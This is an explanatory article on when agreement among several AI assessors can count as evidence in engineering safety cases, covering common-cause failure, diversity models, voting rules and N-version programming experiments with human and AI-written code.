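# Redundant AI assessors as safety evidence: when agreement between models earns credit and when it does not

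## What does it mean to give an AI assessment safety credit?

Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and power stations have to show that their systems are safe, and they increasingly use AI models to help. A model may read a hazard analysis, check control software or look up the dangers of a chemical. An assessor is any person, program or AI model that judges whether an item is safe or correct. A team that distrusts one model's answer can query two or three more, just as an aircraft carries a spare flight computer. The extra models improve safety only if they fail on different cases from the first.

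Such a judgment has to count in a safety case. *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that justifies the safety of an installation at each stage of its life. It contains claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. One claim might be that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier against the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate. The evidence consists of facts from engineering calculations, test results, operating experience and data on how people perform. An AI model's verdict that a design is safe becomes evidence of this kind only once somebody can show how often the model's verdicts are right on similar items.

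### Advice and credit

Safety credit is the amount of risk reduction or assurance that may be claimed for a measure in a safety argument. Suppose a dangerous pressure rise occurs in a plant ten times a year, and an automatic shutdown system fails to respond one time in a hundred. The safety case may then be based on one unprotected pressure rise every ten years instead of ten every year. This hundredfold reduction is the shutdown system's safety credit, and the rest of the plant's design can rely on it.

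In most safety work that uses AI, no one has claimed safety credit for the AI's output. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had a human analyst discuss three versions of a simple system with ChatGPT and use its replies to think of possible causes of hazards. The chatbot added candidates to the analyst's list, but the analyst stayed responsible for the list. A model's opinion counts as credit rather than advice if removing it from the safety case means that a claimed failure rate, or anyone's stated confidence in that rate, would have to change.

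Even when a safety case claims no credit for an AI model, the model's advice can cause harm. The *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, puts AI systems that only inform or advise in the low-risk class, those with limited control in the medium class and fully autonomous ones in the high class. But it adds that an advisory system may carry a high risk if it could mislead operators about a critical decision.

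In its guide, ONR asks for openness about where AI was used in a safety case, whether in drafting, compiling arguments or analysis, and expects the operator to oversee the results. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its broader principles, contains a similar expectation, with disclosure wherever AI had a substantial influence. Consultation on the draft closed on 18 September, and the final version was expected in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). These expectations cover disclosure and oversight, but not how much weight an AI verdict should carry.

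### Runtime channels and advance reviewers

People often confuse two jobs that an AI assessor can do. It can be a runtime channel, which is one of several parts that can each perform the same safety function while the system operates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a channel of this kind, in which models read European Chemicals Agency pages and return the official hazard statements for a substance. An AI assessor can also be an advance reviewer, which examines a design, a piece of code or a safety argument before anyone relies on it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) had four models review assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases, and found that human reviewers still had to refine the results.

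Both jobs are part of ordinary safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, summarise the traditional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements cover the hazards, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble the case. They can verify the system beforehand, by analysing the finished design, or during operation, with a monitor that watches its behaviour and intervenes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace all of them to the check of requirements against hazards and, through it, to the earlier steps, where a reviewer of hazard analyses would work.

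The two jobs differ in how much a single error affects. A runtime channel that misreads one chemical record gives one wrong answer and may still read the next record correctly. If an advance reviewer overlooks a design fault, every copy of the system will have that fault and can fail when the conditions that trigger it occur.

They also earn different kinds of credit. Bloomfield and Rushby ask an assurance case for two judgments, how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An engineer might be 95% confident, for instance, that a catastrophic failure has a probability below one in a billion per hour. A runtime channel can improve the failure rate itself. A reviewer that finds nothing wrong leaves the system exactly as it was, and can add only to the confidence. (A reviewer that finds a fault does improve the system, once somebody repairs it.)

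### Why a copy does not cure a design fault

A demand is one occasion on which an assessor or channel must give the right answer. In the chemical pipeline, a demand is one substance; for a reviewer, it might be one hazard analysis or one change to a program. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the assessor fails on a randomly drawn demand, so it is 0.03 for an assessor that fails on 3 of every 100. This probability depends on the mix of demands, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, so a harder mix raises it even if the assessor stays the same.

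Failures are either random or systematic. A random failure happens by chance, usually through wear, such as when a bearing seizes or a circuit burns out. A systematic failure comes from design, specification or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Redundancy, which means using more than one part for the same function, works well against wear because two sound pumps rarely seize at the same time. It helps much less if both pumps were built from the same faulty design.

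The maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 is the standard example. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the launcher carried two units for measuring its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. Their software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into an integer, with no protection against values too large to convert. On Ariane 5, the value was too large. The backup unit stopped about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, according to the chronology published by Universität Bielefeld. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

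Nothing had worn out, and the board described the shutdown as the loss of "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The specification required each processor to halt when it detected any error. That is reasonable for a random hardware fault, because a working backup can take over. Here the backup ran the same program on the same flight, so the same error halted both processors.

The human reviewers had also shared a mistake. Project partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to leave unprotected, and their reasoning turned out to be wrong for this variable. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The board counted the review process among the factors that contributed to the loss, so the accident involved failures of both runtime redundancy and redundant advance review.

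Engineers use the term "common cause failure" when several channels or assessors fail from one shared cause. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Common cause failures* lists physical causes such as vibration, heat, contamination, miscalibration and bad maintenance, and warns that a reliability model that omits them may dangerously underestimate the risk. Two AI assessors may instead fail together because they share training data, a prompt or a source document, or because they are the same model under two names.

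AI models have something like random failure, since many give different answers when asked the same question twice. Asking again can even out that variation but cannot correct something the model has learned wrongly, so Adelard suggests that engineers treat wrong AI outputs as new sources of systematic faults.

The usual remedy is diversity, meaning deliberate differences between redundant parts that are intended to make them fail on different demands. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, recommends protection channels that rely on different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths or power supplies, and stresses that redundancy does not imply independence. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable overall, but they find it very difficult to say by how much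 or to show that it has helped in a given case.

Models from different developers can also fail in the same way. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models from five developers 60 scenarios built on sensor readings. When one sensor passed its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1.000. When several sensors rose together but each stayed below its own limit, all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning. The models are older, some are small, and one researcher constructed the scenarios, so the result doesn't show how often current models fail together. It does show that a panel could look excellent on one mix of demands and offer almost no protection on another, where the other four models would add nothing to the first.

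### Missed hazards and false alarms

An assessor can miss a hazard by passing something unsafe, or raise a false alarm by stopping something safe. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin. For such a patient, high levels of oxygen under anaesthetic can cause severe and often fatal lung damage, even years after the treatment, and the warning may be buried deep in the patient's record. A summary that omits the warning could lead to the patient's death, whereas a needless warning about another patient takes up some of a consultant's time. Adelard points out that frequent false alarms can also increase risk by straining operators and other equipment.

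Adding assessors changes the two errors in different ways, and the combining rule decides how. Take three assessors, each of which misses 10 of 100 hazardous items and raises a false alarm on 10 of 100 sound ones. The possible results for the panel depend on how far the errors overlap:

| Combining rule | Hazards missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor alone | 10 | 10 |
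| Any-flag rule: one alarm is enough to stop | 0 to 10 | 10 to 30 |
| Majority vote: at least two must raise the alarm | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| Unanimous alarm: all three must raise it | 10 to 30 | 0 to 10 |

Under the any-flag rule, a panel never misses more hazards than its best assessor would alone, but it raises more false alarms. A majority vote can miss more hazards than any of its members. If three assessors each miss 10 hazards, and every missed hazard is missed by exactly two of them, the panel misses 15. The choice of rule also matters when one of the assessors is a person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a workflow of one human and one AI fails only when both miss the same hazard. That is true if either can stop the work, but if the human can dismiss the AI's alarm, the human's mistake alone is enough for the workflow to fail.

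Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemTriage*, saw the effect of a combining rule in practice. They asked AI reviewers whether an automated laboratory should go ahead with a chemical synthesis, in 102 cases drawn from 34 publications. One plan called for 120.5 millilitres of a reagent. With the batch at its specified strength the plan was sound; with no strength on the certificate the right answer was to ask a human; with a weak batch, which would supply only 41.7% of the intended amount, it was to reject the plan. (Such a reviewer works before the reaction starts, but it is a runtime channel all the same, because each proposed run is a new demand.)

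The researchers compared a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a committee of specialist agents. In the 82 cases they could compare, the committee approved 13 sound plans that the single model had held up. The single model referred to a human 18 unresolved cases that the committee had approved or rejected outright. The committee's final rule was part of the problem. A program discarded any specialist's objection it could not match to a suitable record, and approved the plan if no objection survived. When the researchers replayed one recorded case, this rule turned a rejection by the committee's arbiter into an approval.

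The committee's specialists ran on weaker models than Sol, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding reviewers. The replay is clearer evidence, because the specialists' reports stayed fixed and the rule alone produced the approval. In a third workflow, no later stage could overturn a documented failure on an explicit success criterion. Its approval rate for unsupported plans was 21.8 percentage points lower than the committee's, and the rate at which it held up sound plans was 21.9 points lower than the single model's.

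Suppose the three assessors in the table are AI models, and all three return "safe" for a new design. If no two models missed the same hazard, a unanimous "safe" would have been wrong on none of the 100 hazardous items. If all three missed the same ten, it would have been wrong on ten, as often as a single model's verdict. Each model's individual score is the same in both cases. How much more may a safety case claim when three models return "safe" than when one does?

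## Why do two assessors' failure rates not simply multiply?

Suppose three assessors each miss 10 of every 100 dangerous defects. If their misses were unrelated, any two would both miss 1 defect in 100 (10% of 10%), and all three would miss 1 in 1,000. This multiplication works for parts that wear out separately, but for assessors it usually gives far too low a figure, because some defects are harder to spot than others.

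Say that nine defects in ten are easy, and each assessor misses 2% of them. The remaining one in ten is hard, and each assessor misses 82% of those. The overall miss rate is still 10%, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. Assume also that the assessors are independent within each class, so that among hard defects (or among easy ones) a miss by one assessor does not change the chance of a miss by another. The share of defects that two assessors both miss is then

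0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676,

or 6.8% instead of 1%. All three miss 5.5% instead of 0.1%. A majority vote of three misses 9.25%, against 2.8% under full independence, so it barely improves on one assessor.

A defect has a 10% chance of being hard before anyone has looked at it. Once one assessor has missed it, that chance rises to 82%, and the second assessor has a 68% chance of missing it too. Adding more assessors reduces the joint miss rate only slowly, because nearly all the remaining misses are hard defects. It would take 24 assessors to bring the rate at which all of them miss a defect below 1 in 1,000, the rate that multiplying their individual failure rates would give for three.

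### Difficulty alone makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result behind this example. They were studying a technique in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each output. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

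P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the product p² is the best that such a pair can achieve on average. The pair achieves it only if every input is equally difficult. In the worked example the variance is 0.0576, and adding it to 0.01 gives 0.0676.

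This result assumes that the teams work completely separately, with no programmer copying from another or working from the same faulty document, and the failures still coincide. A cause that affects both versions directly can make them coincide more often.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee tried an invented distribution in which the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input caused more than a tenth of versions to fail. A vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but independence predicted a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five that independence predicted. Eckhardt and Lee had little data for estimating a realistic distribution, so these figures illustrate how large the error can be but do not predict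 it for any real system.

The same mathematics applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model by Hughes in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. Two identical pumps supply emergency cooling, and either one is enough. If a tenth of environments stop every pump of that type and the rest stop none, the second pump adds no protection. Littlewood notes that a pump, unlike a program, may also fail today in conditions it survived yesterday. An AI model can likewise miss a defect on one run and catch it on another, so the 82% in the example could mean that 82 of 100 different models always miss a certain defect, or that one model misses it in 82 of 100 runs. The arithmetic for two independent draws is the same in both cases.

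The formula gives the average over all pairs that might have been picked, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers have to measure the dependence between the versions they actually have.

### Methods with different hard cases

In Eckhardt and Lee's model every version comes from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) allowed for two development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint failure rate becomes

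P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose assessor B in the worked example still misses 10% of defects, but the tenth that are hard for B include none that are hard for A. Only 0.36% of defects then get past both assessors, roughly a third of the 1% that multiplication predicts. This advantage disappears if just one in ten of A's hard defects is also hard for B, which brings the joint rate back to 1%. If half of them are, the joint rate is 3.6%.

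Littlewood and Miller showed that a pair can fail together less often than it would if its failures were independent, but a safety case would have to show that its own pair does. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They thought it reasonable, though, to expect some difference between any two methods. If the individual failure rates are held fixed, that difference makes a pair from two methods less likely, on average, to fail together than a pair from one method.

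Holding those rates fixed matters because a team that chose its second assessor only for low correlation could pick the worse one. If A's partner missed 75% of easy defects and 75% of hard ones, its misses would be independent of A's, yet the two together would miss 7.5% of all defects, more than the 6.8% for two assessors like A.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often compress all this into one number. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, splits a channel's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part from causes that defeat every channel at once:

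λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The beta factor β is the fraction of a channel's failures that belong to the shared part. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, apply it to equipment that can fail unnoticed until the next test. With τ as the time between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

- [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2 for two channels when either is enough, and
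- [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ / 2 for three channels when two must work.

If each channel fails on 1% of demands, λτ is 0.02. A pair then fails on about 0.013% of demands when β is zero and 0.11% when β is 0.1. The higher rate is about eight times the lower one, and common causes account for nine tenths of the higher rate. The shared term is the same in both formulas because, in this model, a common cause always makes every channel fail.

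That assumption fits assessors poorly when defects vary in difficulty. For a single demand, the equivalent formula for two assessors is βp + [(1 − β)p]², and a β of 0.665 reproduces the 6.8% in the worked example. The same β predicts that all three assessors miss 6.7% of defects, but they miss 5.5%. It also predicts that a majority vote misses 7.0%, but it misses 9.25%. The model leaves out hard defects that two assessors miss and the third happens to catch, and a majority vote misses those defects.

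Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as the channels improve. Suppose developers eliminate every miss on easy defects but none on hard ones. Each assessor's miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, but the joint rate falls only from 6.76% to 6.72%. A safety case that kept the old β would take credit for a much larger drop in the joint rate than had occurred.

Even a moderate β can change how reliable a system's components must be. Littlewood cites a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands, but with realistic common causes of failure, each must fail on fewer than 0.5%.

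### Effective votes, and what pairs leave out

Work on AI panels more often reports the error correlation φ. For two assessors with the same miss rate p, it is

φ = (joint miss rate − p²) / [p(1 − p)].

It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. In the worked example, φ is 0.0576 / 0.09 = 0.64. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average φ of a panel of k AI judges into an effective number of votes, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

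effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Three assessors with a pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.64 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Adding more such assessors can never raise this number above 1/φ, here about 1.6. These figures come from the variance of an average. If every pair of votes has about the same correlation, the average of k votes is as noisy as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes.

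An effective number of votes is useful as a warning that a panel is smaller than it looks, but it is not a failure rate. It takes no account of accuracy, so nine judges who toss separate coins count as nine full votes. Nor does it fix the all-wrong rate, the share of demands on which every assessor in a panel is wrong. Consider three possible panels of three assessors, each tested on 1,000 defects:

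| Assessors that miss the defect | Panel X | Fully independent panel | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| Exactly one | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In all three panels, each assessor misses 100 defects and each pair jointly misses 10, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the Kish formula gives three effective votes. But the share of defects that all three assessors miss is zero in panel X and 1% in panel Y, ten times what independence predicts. The ranking of the panels also depends on how their votes are combined. If one alarm is enough to flag a defect, X is the best panel and Y the worst. Under a majority vote, X misses 30 defects and Y only 10.

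Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more AI models, no statistic computed from pairs can determine the all-wrong rate, which is how often every model is wrong at once. That rate also limits how accurate any combination of the models can be. A vote, or a program that picks which model to trust, can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so it is wrong whenever all of them are.

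The gap can widen as a panel grows. In one of Chen's models, all assessors fail together on a small share π of demands, and on the rest each fails independently with probability a. With m assessors, the all-wrong rate is π + (1 − π)aᵐ, which never drops below π. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, fitted to the same pairwise correlation predicts a rate that falls towards zero as m increases.

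More data on pairs of components would not reveal how often all of them succeed together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives two sets of probabilities for three components that each succeed 60% of the time. Any two components succeed together equally often in both sets, but all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one set and 33.0% in the other. An engineer who fits a Gaussian copula will report 39.2% even if the true figure is 33.0%. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around 39.2%, and the chance that its lower limit is below the true figure approaches zero.

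### Bounds without any assumption

Some limits hold whatever the dependence. If two assessors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the defects, the share that both miss lies between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

The upper limit applies because two assessors cannot jointly miss more than either misses alone. The lower limit applies because two sets of misses must overlap if they add up to more than 100%. If each assessor misses 10%, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 10%. A safety case based only on the individual miss rates must therefore allow for a joint rate of 10%, so adding a second assessor, or any number of others with the same rate, earns no credit.

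The lower limit is more informative on hard cases. If two assessors each miss 82% of the same hard defects, they must jointly miss at least 64% of them, however different their reasoning, which is 6.4% of all defects in the worked example. Most of the 6.8% therefore comes from both assessors doing badly on the same tenth of the cases, and little of it depends on assuming independence within each class.

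Measuring how often assessors fail together narrows the range of possible joint failure rates. If each of three assessors misses 10% of defects and each pair jointly misses 6.8%, then all three together must miss between 3.5% and 6.8%, and a majority vote must miss between 6.8% and 13.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning for chains of AI agents in which every stage has to succeed. Using individual and pairwise results from a four-stage chain, they could guarantee a success rate of only at least 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised that guarantee to 41.2%, with no assumption about how the stages depend on each other.

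### One alarm or a majority?

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two possible answers to a question. If they vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

The assessors in the worked example are right 90% of the time, which easily meets the condition on accuracy, but they are not independent. As the panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy defects but almost certain to be wrong on hard ones, where each assessor is right only 18% of the time. A majority of three misses 9.25% of defects, a majority of five misses 9.6%, and the miss rate climbs towards 10% as more assessors are added. The best panel size is therefore three, which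 improves on a single assessor by less than one percentage point. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern, with an optimum size beyond which extra versions increase the failure rate. They also showed that this cannot happen if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail.

A majority vote does not always improve when assessors find different defects hard. Suppose that 15% of defects are hard, each for exactly two of the three assessors, so that each assessor still finds 10% of defects hard. The any-flag rule, which fails only when all three miss a defect, now misses 0.2% of defects, down from 5.5%. But the majority vote's miss rate rises from 9.25% to 10.3%, because two assessors that struggle with the same defect can outvote the one that finds it easy. Littlewood and Miller found a best way to spread different methods across certain systems that need only one working version. For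 systems that need two out of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody could check in practice.

False alarms have a difficulty pattern of their own, since some sound designs look dangerous. Suppose it mirrors the pattern for defects, so that each assessor raises an alarm on 2% of ordinary sound designs and on 82% of the one in ten that look suspicious. For three assessors, the rates in per cent are:

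| Combining rule | Misses if independent | Misses with shared hard cases | False alarms if independent | False alarms with shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any-flag rule | 0.1 | 5.5 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
| Majority vote | 2.8 | 9.25 | 2.8 | 9.25 |

Shared difficulty removes most of the any-flag rule's advantage in catching dangerous designs, but it also removes much of the increase in false alarms, because the assessors tend to raise them on the same designs. A majority vote is then almost no better than a single assessor at catching dangerous designs or avoiding false alarms. Which rule is better still depends on how common dangerous designs are. If 100 designs in 10,000 are dangerous, the any-flag rule catches four or five more of them than a single assessor does and raises about 520 more false alarms.

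Shared hard cases also make a unanimous "safe" weaker evidence. Suppose one design in ten is dangerous. After one assessor returns "safe", the chance that the design is dangerous falls to 1 in 82. After all three return "safe", it would fall to about 1 in 6,600 if the assessors were fully independent, but with the shared hard cases in the example it falls only to 1 in 139.

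## Do programs written separately fail separately?

Eckhardt and Lee analysed N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on each output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the technique in 1978, hoping that teams working apart would make different mistakes. Engineers started using it before anyone had properly tested whether they would. The Airbus A310 compared two programs in its slat and flap control and disconnected the system if they disagreed, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their programs disagreed.

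### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a small anti-missile program, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program read radar points, checked 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output values differed from a reference program's.

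Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but they did so on 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

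About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does after rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

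A shared mistake did not always produce shared failures. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but those versions failed together on only eight inputs. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different errors that made versions fail on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the problem.

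### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that a stricter process would have given a different result. They called the programming casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 in an experiment at their own university, UCLA. The UCLA teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

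Knight and Leveson answered their critics publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their work. They wrote that the 200 tests were only an entry check for the experiment, since the students had already tested their own programs, and that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults could not settle the matter, because a voting system fails whenever a majority of versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence.

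A NASA-led study with four universities is stronger evidence than either side's argument. Kelly took part in it, and its teams used a method close to the UCLA one. The teams wrote 20 versions, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The critics may still have been right that better methods reduce joint failures, but nobody had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the independence assumption had not held for the program they studied, not that the technique was useless.

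### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are models with tools for writing and running code. Each of 23 models made one attempt in each of three programming languages, for a total of 69. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-test screening. The other 48 were then tested on a million random inputs.

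Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently. This ratio understates the dependence because one very poor version failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it make up about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that version, about 31 joint failures would be expected, but the other versions still had 429.

Nearly all of the 429 come from a single mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 units from the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions, spanning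 all three languages and different agents, failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those 18 failed on nothing else.

### Voting still helped

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible panel of three from their 48 versions, 17,296 panels in all. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote. The original experiment showed a larger improvement. The rates in this table, per million inputs, follow from the published counts:

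| Versions | One version fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of three, if independent | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 0.3 | 20 |
| The same, without the worst version | 173 | 123 | 0.1 | 18 |

Voting made failures 19 times less frequent among the students' programs, but the reduction would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Other experiments with human programmers also found an improvement. In the NASA-led study, the average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one version to 0.0002 for three. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reviews the evidence and says the known experiments confirm that diverse software is "on average" more reliable than a single version.

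With the coding agents, most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Without that program, voting reduces the mean only from 173 to 123, because 38% of the versions contain the circle mistake. A random panel of three has a 31% chance of containing it in at least two members. Voting works well against faults that few versions share, but it would have increased the failures caused by the circle mistake if more than half of the versions had made it.

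The last column matters for systems that can stop safely when their programs disagree, as the A310's flap control could. Such a system is in danger only if every version fails, as under the any-flag rule. All versions failed together far less often than a majority did, about 20 times per million inputs with the agents' programs.

### When the specification is the shared cause

All the versions in these experiments were written from the same specification, so an ambiguity in it could mislead several programmers at once. Ron and colleagues found that the specification leaves open whether a program should measure the angle between three points on the inside, up to 180 degrees, or may also measure it the other way round, up to 360. The two readings agree in exact arithmetic, but with the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires, they can give different answers close to a threshold,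 and some versions failed there.

"Failed" here means that they disagreed with the reference program, which used the other reading of the document. If the reference and most of the versions had misread the document in the same way, the tests would have counted the wrong answer as correct. A vote would not have caught the error either, because the versions that read the document correctly would have been outvoted.

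Ambiguity does not explain most of the joint failures, though. The question about the circle is clear, and the agents used the wrong geometry to answer it. Knight and Leveson used a specification debugged in an earlier experiment, and they judged that none of the faults the programs shared came from ambiguity or omission. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that measures how much a shared specification contributes to joint failures.

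A specification that prescribes algorithms exactly leaves less room for misreading, but if a prescribed algorithm is wrong, every team will implement the same error. The 64-page UCLA document prescribed algorithms this way, and its authors later acknowledged that part of it was overspecified and had limited the diversity of the programs.

### How much of the possible gain does voting deliver?

One specification is limited evidence for a general claim. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then grouped the remaining programs into panels of three and five,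 and took each panel's majority vote on each of the other tests.

A program or panel counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge whether that is a lot, the researchers compared the gain with what independent failures would have allowed:

redundancy effectiveness = sum of (panel's result − members' average) / sum of (panel's expected result if independent − members' average).

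Both sums run over many panels. In a panel of three programs that each fail one of ten tests, no program passes everything, so the members' average score is 0. If their failures were independent, at least two of the three would pass any given test with probability 0.972, and the panel would pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. An actual panel scores 1 if no two members fail the same test and 0 otherwise. If 32 of 100 such panels pass everything, the gains add up to 32 and the possible gains to about 75, so redundancy effectiveness is about 0.43.

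Nogueira and colleagues found the same figure for panels of three, and 0.44 for panels of five. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Using a single language reduced it less, to 0.37, and using a single style of prompt made almost no difference. The problems had precise specifications with one correct behaviour each, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

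The independence baseline is demanding because it treats all tests as equally hard. Programs fail together more often when some tests are harder than others, even if they share no misconceptions, so we can't tell from a score of 0.43 how much of the loss comes from shared misconceptions. The researchers partly separated the two causes by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on extreme inputs 72% did.

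For one task about connected areas on a grid, reading the code showed that most of the 34 faulty programs had made the same error of relying on totals such as the size of the grid and ignoring how the values were arranged. The scores partly hid this because the programs failed in 16 different patterns. Low correlation on one set of tests may therefore not carry over to another set that exposes the common error more fully.

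Most of the twelve models are now small or old. In the study, stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed together. The best single model reached a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair. A team with one clearly superior model might do better to use it alone than to let weaker models outvote it.

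### What a clean test record leaves open

Of the 17,296 panels that Ron and colleagues formed, 11,844 never failed. However, 10,296 panels could not have failed, because each included at least two of the 27 versions (out of 48) that had no failures. The other 7,000 panels each had at least two flawed members, so they better measure what diversity contributed. Of these, 1,548 (22%) never failed, because their flawed members failed on different inputs.

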